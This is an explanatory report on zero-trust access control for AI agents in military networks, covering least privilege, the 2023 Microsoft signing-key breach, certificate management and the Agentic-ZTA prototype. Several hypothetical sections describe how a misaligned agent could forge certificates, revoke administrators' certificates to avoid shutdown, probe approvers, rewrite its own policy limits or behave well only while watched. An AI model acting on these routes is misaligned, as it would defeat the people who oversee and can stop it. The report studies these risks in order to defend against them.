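Random checks can catch an omission without anyone predicting which fact the agent will leave out. Suppose an officer compares one plan in ten, chosen at random, with the source records and always notices a serious omission in the plans she checks. If the agent leaves something important out of 20 plans, the chance that she catches it at least once is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If it does so in only one plan, the chance is 10%. Random checks are therefore good at detecting an agent that repeatedly omits important facts, but much less likely to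 stop one that misleads her only once, on a critical plan.

### When the smallest set of permissions is still large

Least privilege might seem to be the answer, since an agent that can read less should be able to do less harm. But an agent with standing permissions needs enough for every task it might have to carry out:

minimum permissions = need(task 1) ∪ need(task 2) ∪ … ∪ need(task n)

The symbol ∪ means the sets are combined. Suppose each supply plan uses only 4 of the 12 databases, but a different 4 each time. Over a month the agent uses all 12, so an audit of unused permissions finds nothing to remove. Issuing permissions for one task at a time would reduce this set if someone can say beforehand which 4 databases a plan will need. That is harder to predict for Agent Network, whose agents are supposed to scan for developments nobody has asked about.

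Narrower permissions can also make a plan worse. If the headquarters had removed the agent's access to the engineers' database, the agent would certainly have missed the bridge. Fewer read permissions reduce how much an agent can leak, but they also give it less information to plan with, and a security team that thinks only about leaks may not notice the effect on planning.

Even for leaks, the size of the set can be misleading. Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom describes an AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply chains, equipment readiness and deployments, all properly protected. When asked which units are likely to have problems in the next 60 days, the system combines this information into an assessment of the force's weak points. "No single document contained that assessment," he says in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate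 Policy*. The example is hypothetical, but it shows why the strictest tag among a plan's sources may still be too weak for the plan itself.

The Department of War's AI strategy also encourages wider access. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office can order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who refuses its request has to justify the refusal within seven days. A new board can waive non-statutory requirements, which might include some internal security rules. The strategy doesn't say whether an agent counts as a "user", so it would be wrong to read it as giving every agent access to everything. But an official who wants to keep a planning agent out of a database now has to justify the refusal, whereas least privilege requires the people who want access to justify it.

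The strategy also says that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It is unclear whether "alignment" here refers to the aims of AI systems or to agreement between offices. The strategy calls for the latest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Each time the model changes, an officer's experience with the old agent's plans becomes a less reliable guide to the new agent's plans.

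### Harmless permissions that combine

Least privilege is normally applied to one identity at a time. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that this is not enough for agents, for two reasons he calls gatekeeping and composition. In gatekeeping, an agent that can't read sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access to it. In composition, an agent's power depends partly on what the agents it can influence are able to do. Saltzer and Schroeder raised a similar problem for human users in their question about O'Hara, and Parisel proposes a way to measure it.

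The theory represents an organisation as a tree, with the whole organisation at depth 0, its divisions at depth 1, and so on down to individual files and systems. Every permission is a permission to do something to one of these resources. For permissions a and b on different resources, the distance is

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the lowest unit that contains both resources. F is a number from 1 to 2 that depends on the more sensitive of the two. The distance is 0 if both permissions concern the same resource. Parisel calls d the "blast radius", but it measures how far apart two permissions are in the organisation, not how much damage they can do. As he acknowledges, reading a file and deleting it are at distance 0.

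One agent, U, can influence another, V, if U can write to something V reads. The strength of that influence, Φ(U → V), is the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. U can also influence V if the two can exchange messages, and Φ is then the largest distance between any permission of U and any permission of V. In the theory, an arrow runs from U to V if Φ is at least θ, a threshold the organisation chooses. U's "effective autonomy" is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows.

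A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets these conditions:

- no agent's effective autonomy contains two permissions that are further apart than a budget, τ;
- the organisation has explicitly allowed every arrow;
- no agents are in a position to collude.

Collusion in this sense exists, regardless of intent, if one agent can approve another's access and a path of arrows connects them in either direction. It also exists if a path of arrows combines permissions from two areas that the organisation wants to keep separate.

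Parisel's examples include a pair of agents in an invented company. The requester writes a market-risk report and puts evidence in a review queue. The decider reads that evidence, can also read a deployment policy, and writes a decision that releases a document to the requester. The risk report belongs to finance and the deployment policy to engineering, and both departments are in the same division, so D is 1. With F at 1.75, the influence is

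Φ(requester → decider) = 1.75 × 2^−3 = 0.21875

The company has set θ at exactly this value, so there is an arrow. The requester supplies the evidence for a decision about its own access, which counts as collusion under the theory. Both agents are well below the budget of 0.5, and someone who reviewed their permissions one by one might find nothing wrong.

The arrow exists only because the decider can read the deployment policy, which may have nothing to do with the decision. Without that permission, the largest distance falls to 1.75 × 2^−5, or about 0.055. The arrow disappears and the arrangement no longer counts as collusion under the theory, although the requester still writes the evidence for its own approval. Lowering θ would restore the arrow but also add many others that someone would have to review. Parisel presents the theory as a way to find arrangements that deserve a closer look,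 and has not tested it on a real organisation.

The planning agent and the officer form a similar pair, if a person can count as an agent in the theory. The planning agent writes the paper that she relies on when she approves its draft orders. If their permissions differ enough to produce an arrow, the pair would count as colluding under the theory, which would reveal a danger that the access check misses. However, the headquarters created this arrangement deliberately, and the pair would still count as colluding if the officer checked the bridge herself.

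Dividing the work between several agents doesn't solve the problem either. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal recommends this approach, with each agent holding only the privileges its part requires. The headquarters could have one agent for intelligence and one for logistics, but they would have to exchange their findings to produce a single plan. If the two areas have only the whole headquarters in common, D is 0, and with F at 1.75 the distance is 0.875. Both agents would exceed a budget of 0.5, just as the single agent did. Dividing the work would still help against an intruder who took over one agent, because that agent could not open the other's databases directly.

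The 60,000 agents on GenAI.mil form about 3.6 billion ordered pairs to examine. If each agent had 14 permissions, checking every pair would take at most about 700 billion comparisons, which is feasible for a computer. The harder work is for people, who would first have to record where every resource belongs, how sensitive it is and who can approve access to it.

### Cossa and Kindervag on AI agents

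Douglas Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, thinks AI has turned zero trust "on its head". He says in Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) that organisations used to give the least access possible, or none, and now give an agent "everything it needs to be operating independently".

Strictly, they are the same, since least privilege already allows whatever the job requires. The job, however, has grown. The rule keeps a clerk who handles fuel orders for one depot out of nearly the whole network, but it keeps an agent that plans for an entire headquarters out of much less. So Cossa overstates the break with the principle, but he is right that it now provides less protection.

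He wants to start with a common identity system, which the government doesn't yet have across its agencies. His office planned to begin pilot programs in autumn 2026. The second part is "fine-grain entitlements", detailed rules about which data each person, device or agent may have. The identity system would identify the agent that wrote the options paper. The rules could limit that agent to bridges in its own region, but they would not make it mention the damaged one.

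Kindervag is more confident. In March 2026, as chief evangelist at Illumio, he said zero trust suits AI because it requires deciding only "whether a connection should exist at all", not whether a system is "good" or "bad", according to Professional Security. He also warned that agents can behave like malicious insiders. Illumio has a commercial interest in this view.

The argument still has considerable merit because operators cannot reliably tell whether an agent has the aims they intended, and a rule that works without that knowledge is very useful. The planning agent doesn't need a connection to the public internet or to the system that releases orders. If the headquarters blocks both, it prevents a misaligned agent from using them without hindering a well-behaved one.

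The test is harder for connections that have to exist. The agent must be able to read the engineers' database, because otherwise every plan would ignore the bridges. It must also be able to write the options paper, because there is no reason to have the agent if it can't. Kindervag says organisations can make AI systems do "only what they are explicitly allowed to do". The headquarters has explicitly allowed this agent to write the paper, so his rule permits a misleading paper as well as an honest one.

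Kindervag could reply that he also wants organisations to inspect traffic and validate every interaction. An inspector could compare the paper with the databases and catch a false number. But to notice that the paper left out the bridge, the inspector would have to know that the bridge mattered. That would require judging whether the plan is good, even if nobody judges the agent.

In this case the headquarters would do better to add a connection than to remove one. It could let the officer search the engineers' database herself, or have a second planner work from the same records without seeing the first paper. A 20-minute delay would be reasonable for a convoy that will be on the road for 9 hours, but much harder to justify for Agent Network, which is meant to give commanders their options within seconds.

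## Key management and the 2023 Microsoft breach

The key agent is a hypothetical program that issues and revokes certificates for 5,000 devices. An officer has to release the planning agent's orders, but other computers act on the key agent's certificates automatically, without anyone's approval. In 2023 a Chinese espionage group used one stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials, which showed how useful this kind of authority can be to an attacker.

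### What a key-management system does

A cryptographic key is a value that a program uses to encrypt or sign data. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a NIST draft that revises the 2020 version (Barker, 2020), compares a key to the combination of a safe, since even a strong safe is useless against someone who knows the combination. The draft defines key management as handling a key throughout its life, from creation and storage to use and destruction. A key-management system automates this work.

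Suppose the headquarters buys a laptop. The laptop creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one to the key agent. The agent checks that the laptop belongs to the headquarters. It writes a certificate containing the laptop's name, public key and an expiry date, and signs it with the headquarters' signing key. The agent renews the certificate before it expires. If somebody loses the laptop, the agent revokes the certificate by adding it to a list of certificates that gateways must refuse.

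When the laptop connects, the gateway checks the certificate's signature and expiry date, and the revocation list. It also requires the laptop to sign a random number with its private key, because anyone can copy a certificate, but only the holder of the private key can produce that signature. Someone who steals the laptop's private key can pose as that laptop, while someone who steals the headquarters' signing key can pose as any device, including devices that don't exist.

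Barker and Barker allow a program to own a key but want a human sponsor to be responsible for managing it, including replacing it when necessary. The key agent does this work for all 5,000 devices, so the sponsors may never look at an individual key.

### Why the access decision depends on the signing key

Rose and colleagues include the certificate system among the sources that a policy engine draws on, and the engine depends on it more than on most of the others. The function permit(subject, action, resource, context) needs a subject, which the engine identifies from a certificate or a token. Whoever controls the signing key can therefore choose the subject and get requests allowed without corrupting the policy engine.

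Encryption Consulting, which sells certificate services, notes that zero-trust policy can deny access to a device whose certificate has expired or been revoked. Revoking a certificate is therefore a quick way to cut off a stolen laptop, but it can block a device that somebody needs just as quickly.

Passing an identity check is normally good evidence that an agent is genuine, but not if thieves have the signing key. They may then pass as often as the genuine agent, in which case a pass no longer makes it less likely that the requester is a thief.

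### The forged Microsoft tokens

The fullest account of the 2023 breach is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of US government and industry experts that investigated major incidents. For this review, it interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft. The Board calls the intruders Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for them.

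When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system normally creates and signs a token that identifies the user. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016, so it could forge signed tokens. It didn't need anyone's password, and multi-factor authentication would not have stopped it, because it never logged in.

The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. Microsoft had separate signing keys for organisations, but at customers' request it published both sets of keys in one place. It did not adequately update the software that checked tokens, so a token signed with a consumer key could also open an organisation's account in some applications, including mail. Because of this flaw, the 2016 key gave access to essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

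The key should also have been too old to work, since Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But staff still replaced keys by hand in the consumer system, and Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after a major outage linked to the manual process. Staff received no alerts about the age of active keys.

The intruders got into mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the State and Commerce Departments, and into 503 related personal accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board based its count of 22 on what Microsoft told it, but some reports, such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*, also mention 25 organisations. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

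These numbers are small for a key that could open almost any account. Microsoft believes the intruders limited themselves, weighing what they wanted to read against the risk of detection. The SolarWinds attackers also chose a few targets from a much larger set. In both cases, the number of victims is a poor measure of how well the access controls limited the damage.

### How the State Department noticed

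The State Department's security staff, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. They saw anomalies on 15 June 2023, and the next day an alert rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The rule used a log that records each time a program opens items in a mailbox. Staff had worked out which applications normally accessed the department's mailboxes, and the rule flagged departures from that pattern.

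The alerts could have had an innocent cause, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day. State later told the FBI that access to its mailboxes had begun on 13 June, which would mean the rule detected the intrusion within about three days. Other victims had been exposed since at least mid-May.

Behaviour monitoring worked better in this breach than in the SolarWinds case. The forged tokens got the intruders past the identity check, but their activity still looked different in the log. CISA reproduced the email theft in a test and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving these log entries.

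Few other victims, if any, had the log. Microsoft sold it as part of a premium licence, and victims with that licence would still have needed people to write rules and follow up the alerts. When Microsoft switched on the logging for the Commerce Department, the log only covered activity from then on. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that providers supply such logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months.

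### Nobody knows how the key got out

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider who copied the key when Microsoft created it to an attacker with a quantum computer. In September 2023 it published what it called the most probable explanation. A signing system had crashed in April 2021 and left a file containing the key. Staff moved this file to a less protected network, where Storm-0558 could reach it through an engineer's account.

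Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash file containing the key. It told the Board this in November but did not correct its public account until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Its leading hypothesis is still an operational error of this general kind.

Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft connects that intrusion to the 2023 breach because it knows of no other intrusion by the group, which is a reason to suspect a link but weak evidence of one. Microsoft found no sign of a malicious insider and considers one unlikely.

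If Microsoft doesn't know how the key was lost, it can't be sure that it has closed the route or that the intruders took no other keys. The Board blamed missing logs for this gap in knowledge and wants providers to record every access to private keys and keep the records for at least two years after a key expires. Joyce, a member of the panel, writes in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he has seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its foundations since then.

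### From a thief to an authorised agent

The Board recommends that providers replace signing keys automatically and often, for example every month. This is sensible after a breach in which a seven-year-old key still worked. But an organisation that follows the advice has to give a program permission to create and replace its most important keys, which makes that program similar to the key agent.

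The Board also recommends storing keys in isolated systems such as hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that create private keys and keep them inside. Other programs send the module data to sign, and it returns only the signature. If the 2016 key had existed only inside such a module, a crash on another computer could not have put it in a file.

The module accepts requests only from approved clients, and the key agent must be one of them to do its job. The agent submits a certificate, and the module signs it. Often the module receives only a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the certificate, so it can't check whose name it is signing. An intruder who took over the agent's server could also have certificates signed, but only until the operators cut off the server, whereas an intruder with a copied key could keep signing from anywhere.

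The Board's other measures against forged tokens have a similar limit. The table below applies them to certificates.

| Measure | Against a thief with a copied key | Against an authorised agent that goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the key in isolated hardware | Makes the copying much harder | No effect, because the agent doesn't need a copy |
| Record each item at issuance and reject any that are not in the record | Stops forgeries | No effect, because the agent's items are in the record |
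| Replace the signing key every month | Makes an old copy useless | No effect, because the agent uses the new key |
| Add secret data that only the genuine system knows | May expose a forgery | No effect, because the genuine system adds the data |
| Use a separate key for each customer or unit | Limits the harm to one unit | Limits the harm if the agent can use only one of the keys |

Only the measure in the last row helps much against the agent. The headquarters could divide its devices among five signing keys, each with its own agent, so that one agent could affect at most 1,000 devices. If all five agents ran the same faulty software, though, they could still affect all the devices.

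A misbehaving agent would also be harder to investigate. Once Microsoft invalidated the 2016 key, its own systems no longer signed anything with it, so every new token with that signature had to come from the intruders. This helped Microsoft work out whom they had targeted. The key agent's false certificates would have the same signature as its 5,000 genuine ones, so someone would have to check each certificate against the facts.

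### Harm through valid issuing and revoking

Suppose the planning agent's server is one of the 5,000 devices. The key agent creates a new key pair, writes a certificate that pairs the new public key with the server's name, and has the module sign it. The key agent can now connect to the supply-order table as the planning agent. The certificate passes the signature, expiry and revocation checks, and the key agent can sign the gateway's random number because it has the matching private key. The real server keeps working, so nobody notices an interruption.

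With this certificate, the key agent has added the planning agent's 14 permissions to its own. If the average device has 20 permissions, the 5,000 devices have a total of 100,000, ten times the 10,000 pairs the agent can reach directly. Context can still limit the damage, because the gateway may detect that the request comes from the wrong machine if it gets a device's location or software condition from a system that doesn't rely on the key agent's certificates.

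Revoking certificates is cruder and faster. At ten a second, the agent could revoke all 5,000 in a little over eight minutes. Recovery would take much longer if the devices used their certificates to log in to the renewal service, because they could no longer request new ones. If a technician needs 15 minutes to restore each device by hand, the work would take 1,250 hours, or about 16 days for ten technicians on eight-hour shifts.

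A misaligned agent could do more harm by revoking a few well-chosen certificates than by revoking thousands. It might start with those of the workstations from which administrators can shut it down. Each request would be within its permissions, and so few revocations would not look unusual in a network of this size. The headquarters should therefore make sure administrators can stop the agent without using a certificate it controls.

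### Approval, limits and logs

The obvious remedy is to let the key agent request certificates but not approve them, which is separation of privilege applied to signing. The approver needs information that doesn't come from the agent. If it only checks whether the server's name is in the inventory, it would accept the false certificate for the planning agent's server. Many devices have a security chip that can prove it created a particular key. An approver that required this proof would reject the certificate, because the key agent created the key outside the server's chip.

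Rate limits work better for revoking certificates than for issuing them. If the agent may revoke only 50 certificates an hour and somebody notices a fault after two hours, 100 devices lose access instead of 5,000. But a single false certificate is enough to impersonate the planning agent, and no practical hourly limit on issuing would prevent that.

Choosing a limit that also works in an emergency is hard. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules for the public web, requires issuers to revoke a certificate within 24 hours in certain cases. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) infers from this that website operators should be able to replace a certificate just as quickly. If the headquarters adopted the same standard for all 5,000 devices at once, it would need about 208 revocations an hour, and at that rate a two-hour fault would cut off more than 400 devices.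 A low limit that two administrators can lift together is probably better.

Issuance logs help people detect unauthorized certificates after they are issued. On the public web, issuers record new certificates in public logs, which website owners can search for certificates they never requested. A headquarters would not want to publish its device names, so it could instead keep an internal log that the key agent can add to but not alter. The person responsible for the planning agent's server would then get a message about any new certificate in the server's name.

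The log doesn't prevent the first misuse. If the owner checks it once a day, a false certificate could work for up to 24 hours before anyone sees it. Someone must also recognise the certificate as false, which is harder when devices renew their certificates every few weeks and most messages are routine.

### Short lifetimes and the 47-day schedule

The maximum lifetime of a public web certificate is falling from 398 days to 47. The CA/Browser Forum approved the change in April 2025, with no votes against. The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 in March 2029, according to SSLInsights' *CA/Browser Forum’s 47-Day Certificate Roadmap*.

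The CA/Browser Forum argues for shorter certificate lifetimes because a certificate records facts that were true on the day of issue and may since have changed. A domain may get a new owner, for example, while the old owner still has a valid certificate for it. Revocation is meant to handle such cases, but the Forum considers it unreliable. Issuers don't always revoke on time, and a browser that checks a certificate's status may get a late response or none. An expiry date takes effect without further action by the issuer.

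The schedule covers only certificates for servers that people reach over the public internet. It does not govern the keys that armed forces use on their own networks, so a headquarters could keep lifetimes of a year or more. The Forum's argument about revocation is also weaker on those networks, because a zero-trust gateway can check a current revocation list on the same network before allowing a connection.

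Still, the schedule pressures organisations to automate. *SSL/TLS Certificate*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison help page for staff, strongly recommends that those who renew certificates by hand switch to a protocol that automates issuing, renewing and revoking them. The arithmetic for 5,000 devices shows why, assuming that renewals are spread evenly, each device renews on its certificate's last day, and a person takes three minutes to approve each renewal.

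| Lifetime | Renewals a day | Hours of approval a day |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days | about 13 | 0.6 |
| 200 days | 25 | 1.25 |
| 100 days | 50 | 2.5 |
| 47 days | about 106 | 5.3 |

Shortening certificate lifetimes from 398 days to 47 turns approving renewals from a short morning task into most of one person's job. Someone who approves 106 nearly identical requests a day will probably stop reading them. The headquarters could let software approve a renewal if the name stays the same and the device proves that it still has the old key. People would then approve only first certificates, name changes and bulk revocations.

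Short lifetimes limit how long an undetected false certificate works, but they don't help much against the agent that issued it, because the agent can issue another. They also make it more dangerous for the agent to stop renewing certificates. If it did, about 13 devices a day would lose their certificates under the old lifetime, and about 106 would under the new one. An access check can't prevent this because there is no request to refuse, so the headquarters needs a separate alarm for certificates that are about to expire.

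### Two signers out of three

If software has to approve most requests, several independent programs could share the decision. In threshold signing, each signer holds a share of the signing key, and a set number of signers must take part to produce a valid signature. No signer needs the whole key. An administrator can switch off an ordinary approval step, but one signer in a 2-of-3 scheme can't produce a signature without a second. Revocation lists also need signatures, so the same scheme can protect against a bad bulk revocation.

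Suppose each of three signers wrongly approves a bad request with probability p = 0.01, and their errors are independent. The bad certificate gets through if exactly two signers err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

P(bad certificate signed) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

= 3 × 0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.000001

= 0.000298, or about 0.0003

Out of 10,000 bad requests, a single signer would approve 100 and the 2-of-3 scheme would approve about 3. The scheme also keeps working when one signer is offline. Requiring all three signatures would reduce approvals to one in a million bad requests, but if each signer were offline 1% of the time, the headquarters could not sign anything about 3% of the time.

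The calculation assumes that the signers err independently. Suppose all three run the same software and look up devices in the same inventory. If an entry in the inventory is wrong, all three approve the same bad request. When every error is shared, the probability that two or more signers err is the same as the probability that a single signer errs, 0.01, so the headquarters gains nothing from the extra signers. CrowdStrike's validator failed for a related reason, because it relied on the same wrong definitions file as the rules it was checking.

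Even a modest overlap removes most of the benefit. If each signer still errs 1% of the time but a fifth of those errors come from a shared fault, the shared fault contributes 0.002 and independent errors add about 0.0002. The total is about 0.0022, seven times the figure for full independence.

Different signers should therefore check different things. One might require proof from the device's security chip, another might check purchase records that the key agent can't edit, and the third could be a person. This seems to conflict with the Board's advice that all of a provider's services should use the same software to check tokens. That advice makes sense where each service makes its own decision, as Microsoft's did, because a flaw in one was enough to let the intruders in, and more varieties of software meant more chances of a flaw. In threshold signing, two signers have to agree, so a flaw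 that only one of them has is not enough.

A figure such as 0.0003 is also a better estimate for accidents than for a misaligned agent, which could look for requests that the signers handle badly. Even if its attempts were blind and independent, an agent would have about an even chance of getting a bad certificate within 2,300 tries, which software could make in minutes. The signers should therefore stop accepting an agent's requests after a few refusals, until a person has reviewed what it asked for.

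## AI agents that make the access decisions

A policy decision point that people configure sets most of the limits on the planning agent and the key agent. An organisation can also let an AI agent make the access decisions. That agent then has a very broad permission, because it decides what every other subject may do.

### NIST's warnings about the decision point

Section 5.1 of SP 800-207 describes the policy engine and policy administrator as the key components of the enterprise, since resources can't communicate without their approval. An enterprise administrator who can edit the engine's rules may make unapproved changes, or mistakes that disrupt operations. A compromised policy administrator could open resources to a device that the rules would exclude. Rose and colleagues want organisations to configure and monitor both properly, and to log and audit every configuration change. Logging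 helps people find and reverse bad changes, but it doesn't prevent them.

In Section 5.7, Rose and colleagues discuss AI and other software agents that manage security, sometimes in place of a human administrator. They think the biggest risk is that the software will mistake harmless activity for an attack or an attack for harmless activity, and they recommend regular retuning to correct such mistakes. They also worry that outsiders could trick the agent or steal its credentials.

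They don't discuss an agent with aims of its own. Retuning might do little to stop such an agent, because a few deliberate exceptions would barely change its error rate. Elsewhere they suggest stricter identity checks for administrators, but a misaligned agent would pass those because its identity is genuine.

### How Agentic-ZTA scores a request

In *Agentic-ZTA*, Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) built a prototype of NIST's design in which language-model agents make the access decisions. They tested it on a simulated battlefield network that two nations share, with drones, ground sensors and command posts.

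A policy engine agent receives each request from a gateway and can consult eight specialist agents. Three "core" agents handle identities, certificates and known threats, and five supporting agents look at data access policy, the condition of devices, compliance, activity logs and security events. Before answering, an agent retrieves up to five relevant rules from a policy database.

Each agent recommends allowing or denying the request. It also gives a trust score, s, and its confidence in its own assessment, c, both between 0 and 1. The algorithm then works as follows:

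1. If no core agent responds, refuse the request.
2. If any core agent recommends denial, refuse it without consulting the supporting agents.
3. Otherwise, consult the supporting agents and average all the trust scores, weighted by confidence: T = Σcs / Σc.
4. Allow the request if T is at least τ, a threshold for the part of the network that holds the resource.

Roy and colleagues give thresholds of 0.70 for a low-sensitivity zone and 0.85 for a high-sensitivity one. After allowing a request, the policy engine agent issues an access token and re-evaluates the session every ten minutes. After refusing a request, it can revoke the requester's certificate and isolate the requester's sessions.

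In one example, a drone asks to write to the shared data store. The policy engine agent consults four specialists, which all give a trust score of 1.0, with confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95, so T is 1.0. Suppose the data access policy agent had objected instead, with a score of 0.2 and the same confidence of 0.95:

T = (0.95 + 0.70 + 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.2) / 3.30 = 0.77

The high-sensitivity zone would refuse this request and the low-sensitivity zone would allow it. If the agent had objected with a confidence of only 0.3, T would be 0.91 and both zones would allow the request. A low-confidence objection therefore has little effect, even when it is correct.

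Roy and colleagues claim that a compromised agent can at worst block access and can never allow it alone. They are right that no other specialist can override a core agent's refusal. But in the example above, a compromised data access policy agent could change its score from 0.2 to 1.0 and get the request into the high-sensitivity zone. They also overlook the policy engine agent, which issues the tokens and chooses which specialists to consult. In the drone example, it didn't consult the certificate agent.

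All the agents run on the same language model, Llama 3.1, with different instructions and policy databases. If the model has a weakness, several agents may make the same mistake.

### Eight errors in 160 requests

The test used 160 synthetic requests, half of which the system should have allowed. The legitimate requests came from healthy devices with valid certificates and the right clearance. The others had problems such as failed multi-factor authentication, several simultaneous sessions or outdated software.

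The system decided 152 of 160 requests correctly, or 95%. According to Roy and colleagues, it allowed 3 of the 80 requests it should have refused and refused 5 of the 80 it should have allowed. Their results table adds up to 78 requests to refuse and 82 to allow, probably because two figures were swapped, but it also shows eight wrong decisions.

They also wrote the same policies as ordinary if-then rules, which decided all 160 requests correctly. In a timed example, the rules took less than a millisecond. The AI agents took 46 seconds when only the core ones ran, and 134 seconds in an example that also used supporting agents. A batch of 50 simultaneous requests took the agents 82 minutes. The prototype had no graphics processors, so better hardware would probably make the agents much faster.

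Roy and colleagues argue that agents are useful because they can explain their decisions, assess new kinds of attack and adapt to a changed policy without waiting for an administrator to write a rule. They accept that greater accuracy is not the benefit. Their argument is plausible, but the test offers no evidence on new attacks, because the rules already covered every request in it.

The test didn't include a faulty or misaligned decision agent either. The requesters varied, but the same agents judged them all. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test prompt injection, poisoned memory or an agent drifting from its task, and did not measure whether repeated runs give the same answers. If a misaligned policy engine agent wrongly allowed one request in 10,000, a test of 160 requests would have only about a 1.6% chance of including a wrong approval.

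### What military agents are allowed to do

The Pentagon's strategy has a pillar for automation, but no publicly reported military agent is known to have as much authority as the agents in Agentic-ZTA.

Army Cyber Command began building agents for network operations in April 2026. Its staff train them in an isolated test environment before letting them work on the Army's part of the Pentagon network (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). The agents do work such as data engineering and searching for intruders, and 17 groups of them scan the network daily (SC Media, *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command*).

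Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that people still check all of this work and that a governance board decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised. Eubank, the commander, says in TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* that "we have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf". The reports don't mention agents having any authority to change access policy.

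Eubank also says that none of the agents has strayed, and that he wants to reduce the guardrails gradually. Good behaviour under daily checks is some evidence that an agent can be given more freedom, but a misaligned agent might behave well only while people are checking. The checks will also be hard to sustain. Eubank says one agent did in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, so having a person repeat all the work would cancel out the gain in speed.

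Project Griffin, a separate Army pilot, is closer to Agentic-ZTA. When suspicious activity crosses set thresholds, the system is supposed to analyse the context and respond through the network's policy enforcement points, according to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*. Its functions would include changing firewalls and fixing vulnerabilities. SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* says the Army also wants an audit trail, an undo function and a master kill switch. In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for the pilot, worth a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reported that month that the Army had still not decided which actions the agents may take.

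Admiral Frank Bradley, the commander of Special Operations Command, told a conference in August that it was "working toward systems that can auto defend", Breaking Defense reports. He wants networks to base access decisions partly on a device's health, location and behaviour, and to respond to a compromise without someone having to read the logs first. He didn't say that any agent already has this authority.

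Brian Hermann, cyber acquisition chief at DISA, which runs much of the Pentagon's network, expects people to approve AI-written response rules at first and later to let some take effect immediately. He says in MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine* that the department isn't ready to let AI make defensive decisions on its own at scale, partly because an adversary might poison the system.

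In *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026), DISA's director, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, says the department must automate configuration changes to keep up with AI-enabled attacks, but warns that one change can have serious second- and third-order effects. He also says it doesn't matter whether a rogue AI system intends harm, because the defences against intrusion are the same either way. This is reasonable for a system trying to break in, but an agent that runs the defences is already inside and can change them.

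### An agent that can rewrite its own limits

Suppose the headquarters gives a third invented program, an access agent, the job of maintaining the policy. If P is the current policy, R(P) is the access agent's reach under it. But the agent can replace P with another policy, P′, so what it can eventually do is

effective reach = the union of R(P′) over every policy P′ it can write

If nothing else restricts the policies the agent writes, this includes everything behind the gateways. A limit written into P may still prevent accidents, because an agent that never edits the limit stays within it, but it won't stop an agent that is willing to edit it. An agent that controls a signing key has similar power, since it can choose which subject a request appears to come from.

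The access agent can also widen access without changing its own entry in the policy. It could lower a zone's threshold from 0.85 to 0.75, which would let the drone request that scored 0.77 pass. It could mark an unpatched device as healthy. It could also give the planning agent permission to release orders, then write a false record that leads the planning agent to release one. In each case, an audit of the access agent's own permissions would show no change.

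In Agentic-ZTA, the data access policy agent may generate new policies. Roy and colleagues report that changing a policy in the database changed a later decision without retraining. This is useful when the change is right, but it also means that anyone who can write to the database can change the decisions. Roy and colleagues also state that one of their aims is to remove the human step from access control.

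### Limits the agent can't change

The simplest protection is a fixed set of maximum permissions, M, which the access agent has no permission to edit. The gateway allows a request only if both the current policy and M allow it, so no policy the agent writes can give a subject more access than M. For example, M might let the planning agent read 18 databases but never release an order. The access agent could then add six databases to the planning agent's usual 12 in an emergency.

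Fixed rules are fast, as the if-then version of Agentic-ZTA's policies showed, but ordinary software has to enforce them. Roy and colleagues describe their trust formula as deterministic, but in their sample instructions they tell the policy engine agent to apply it and compare the result with the threshold. If the language model does the calculation itself, it could make a mistake or ignore the result.

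Someone also has to keep M up to date. If M is too narrow, it blocks urgent work, and if it is too wide, it hardly limits the agent. The people who edit M could make the unapproved changes that section 5.1 warns about, though they would need to make far fewer changes than the agent does.

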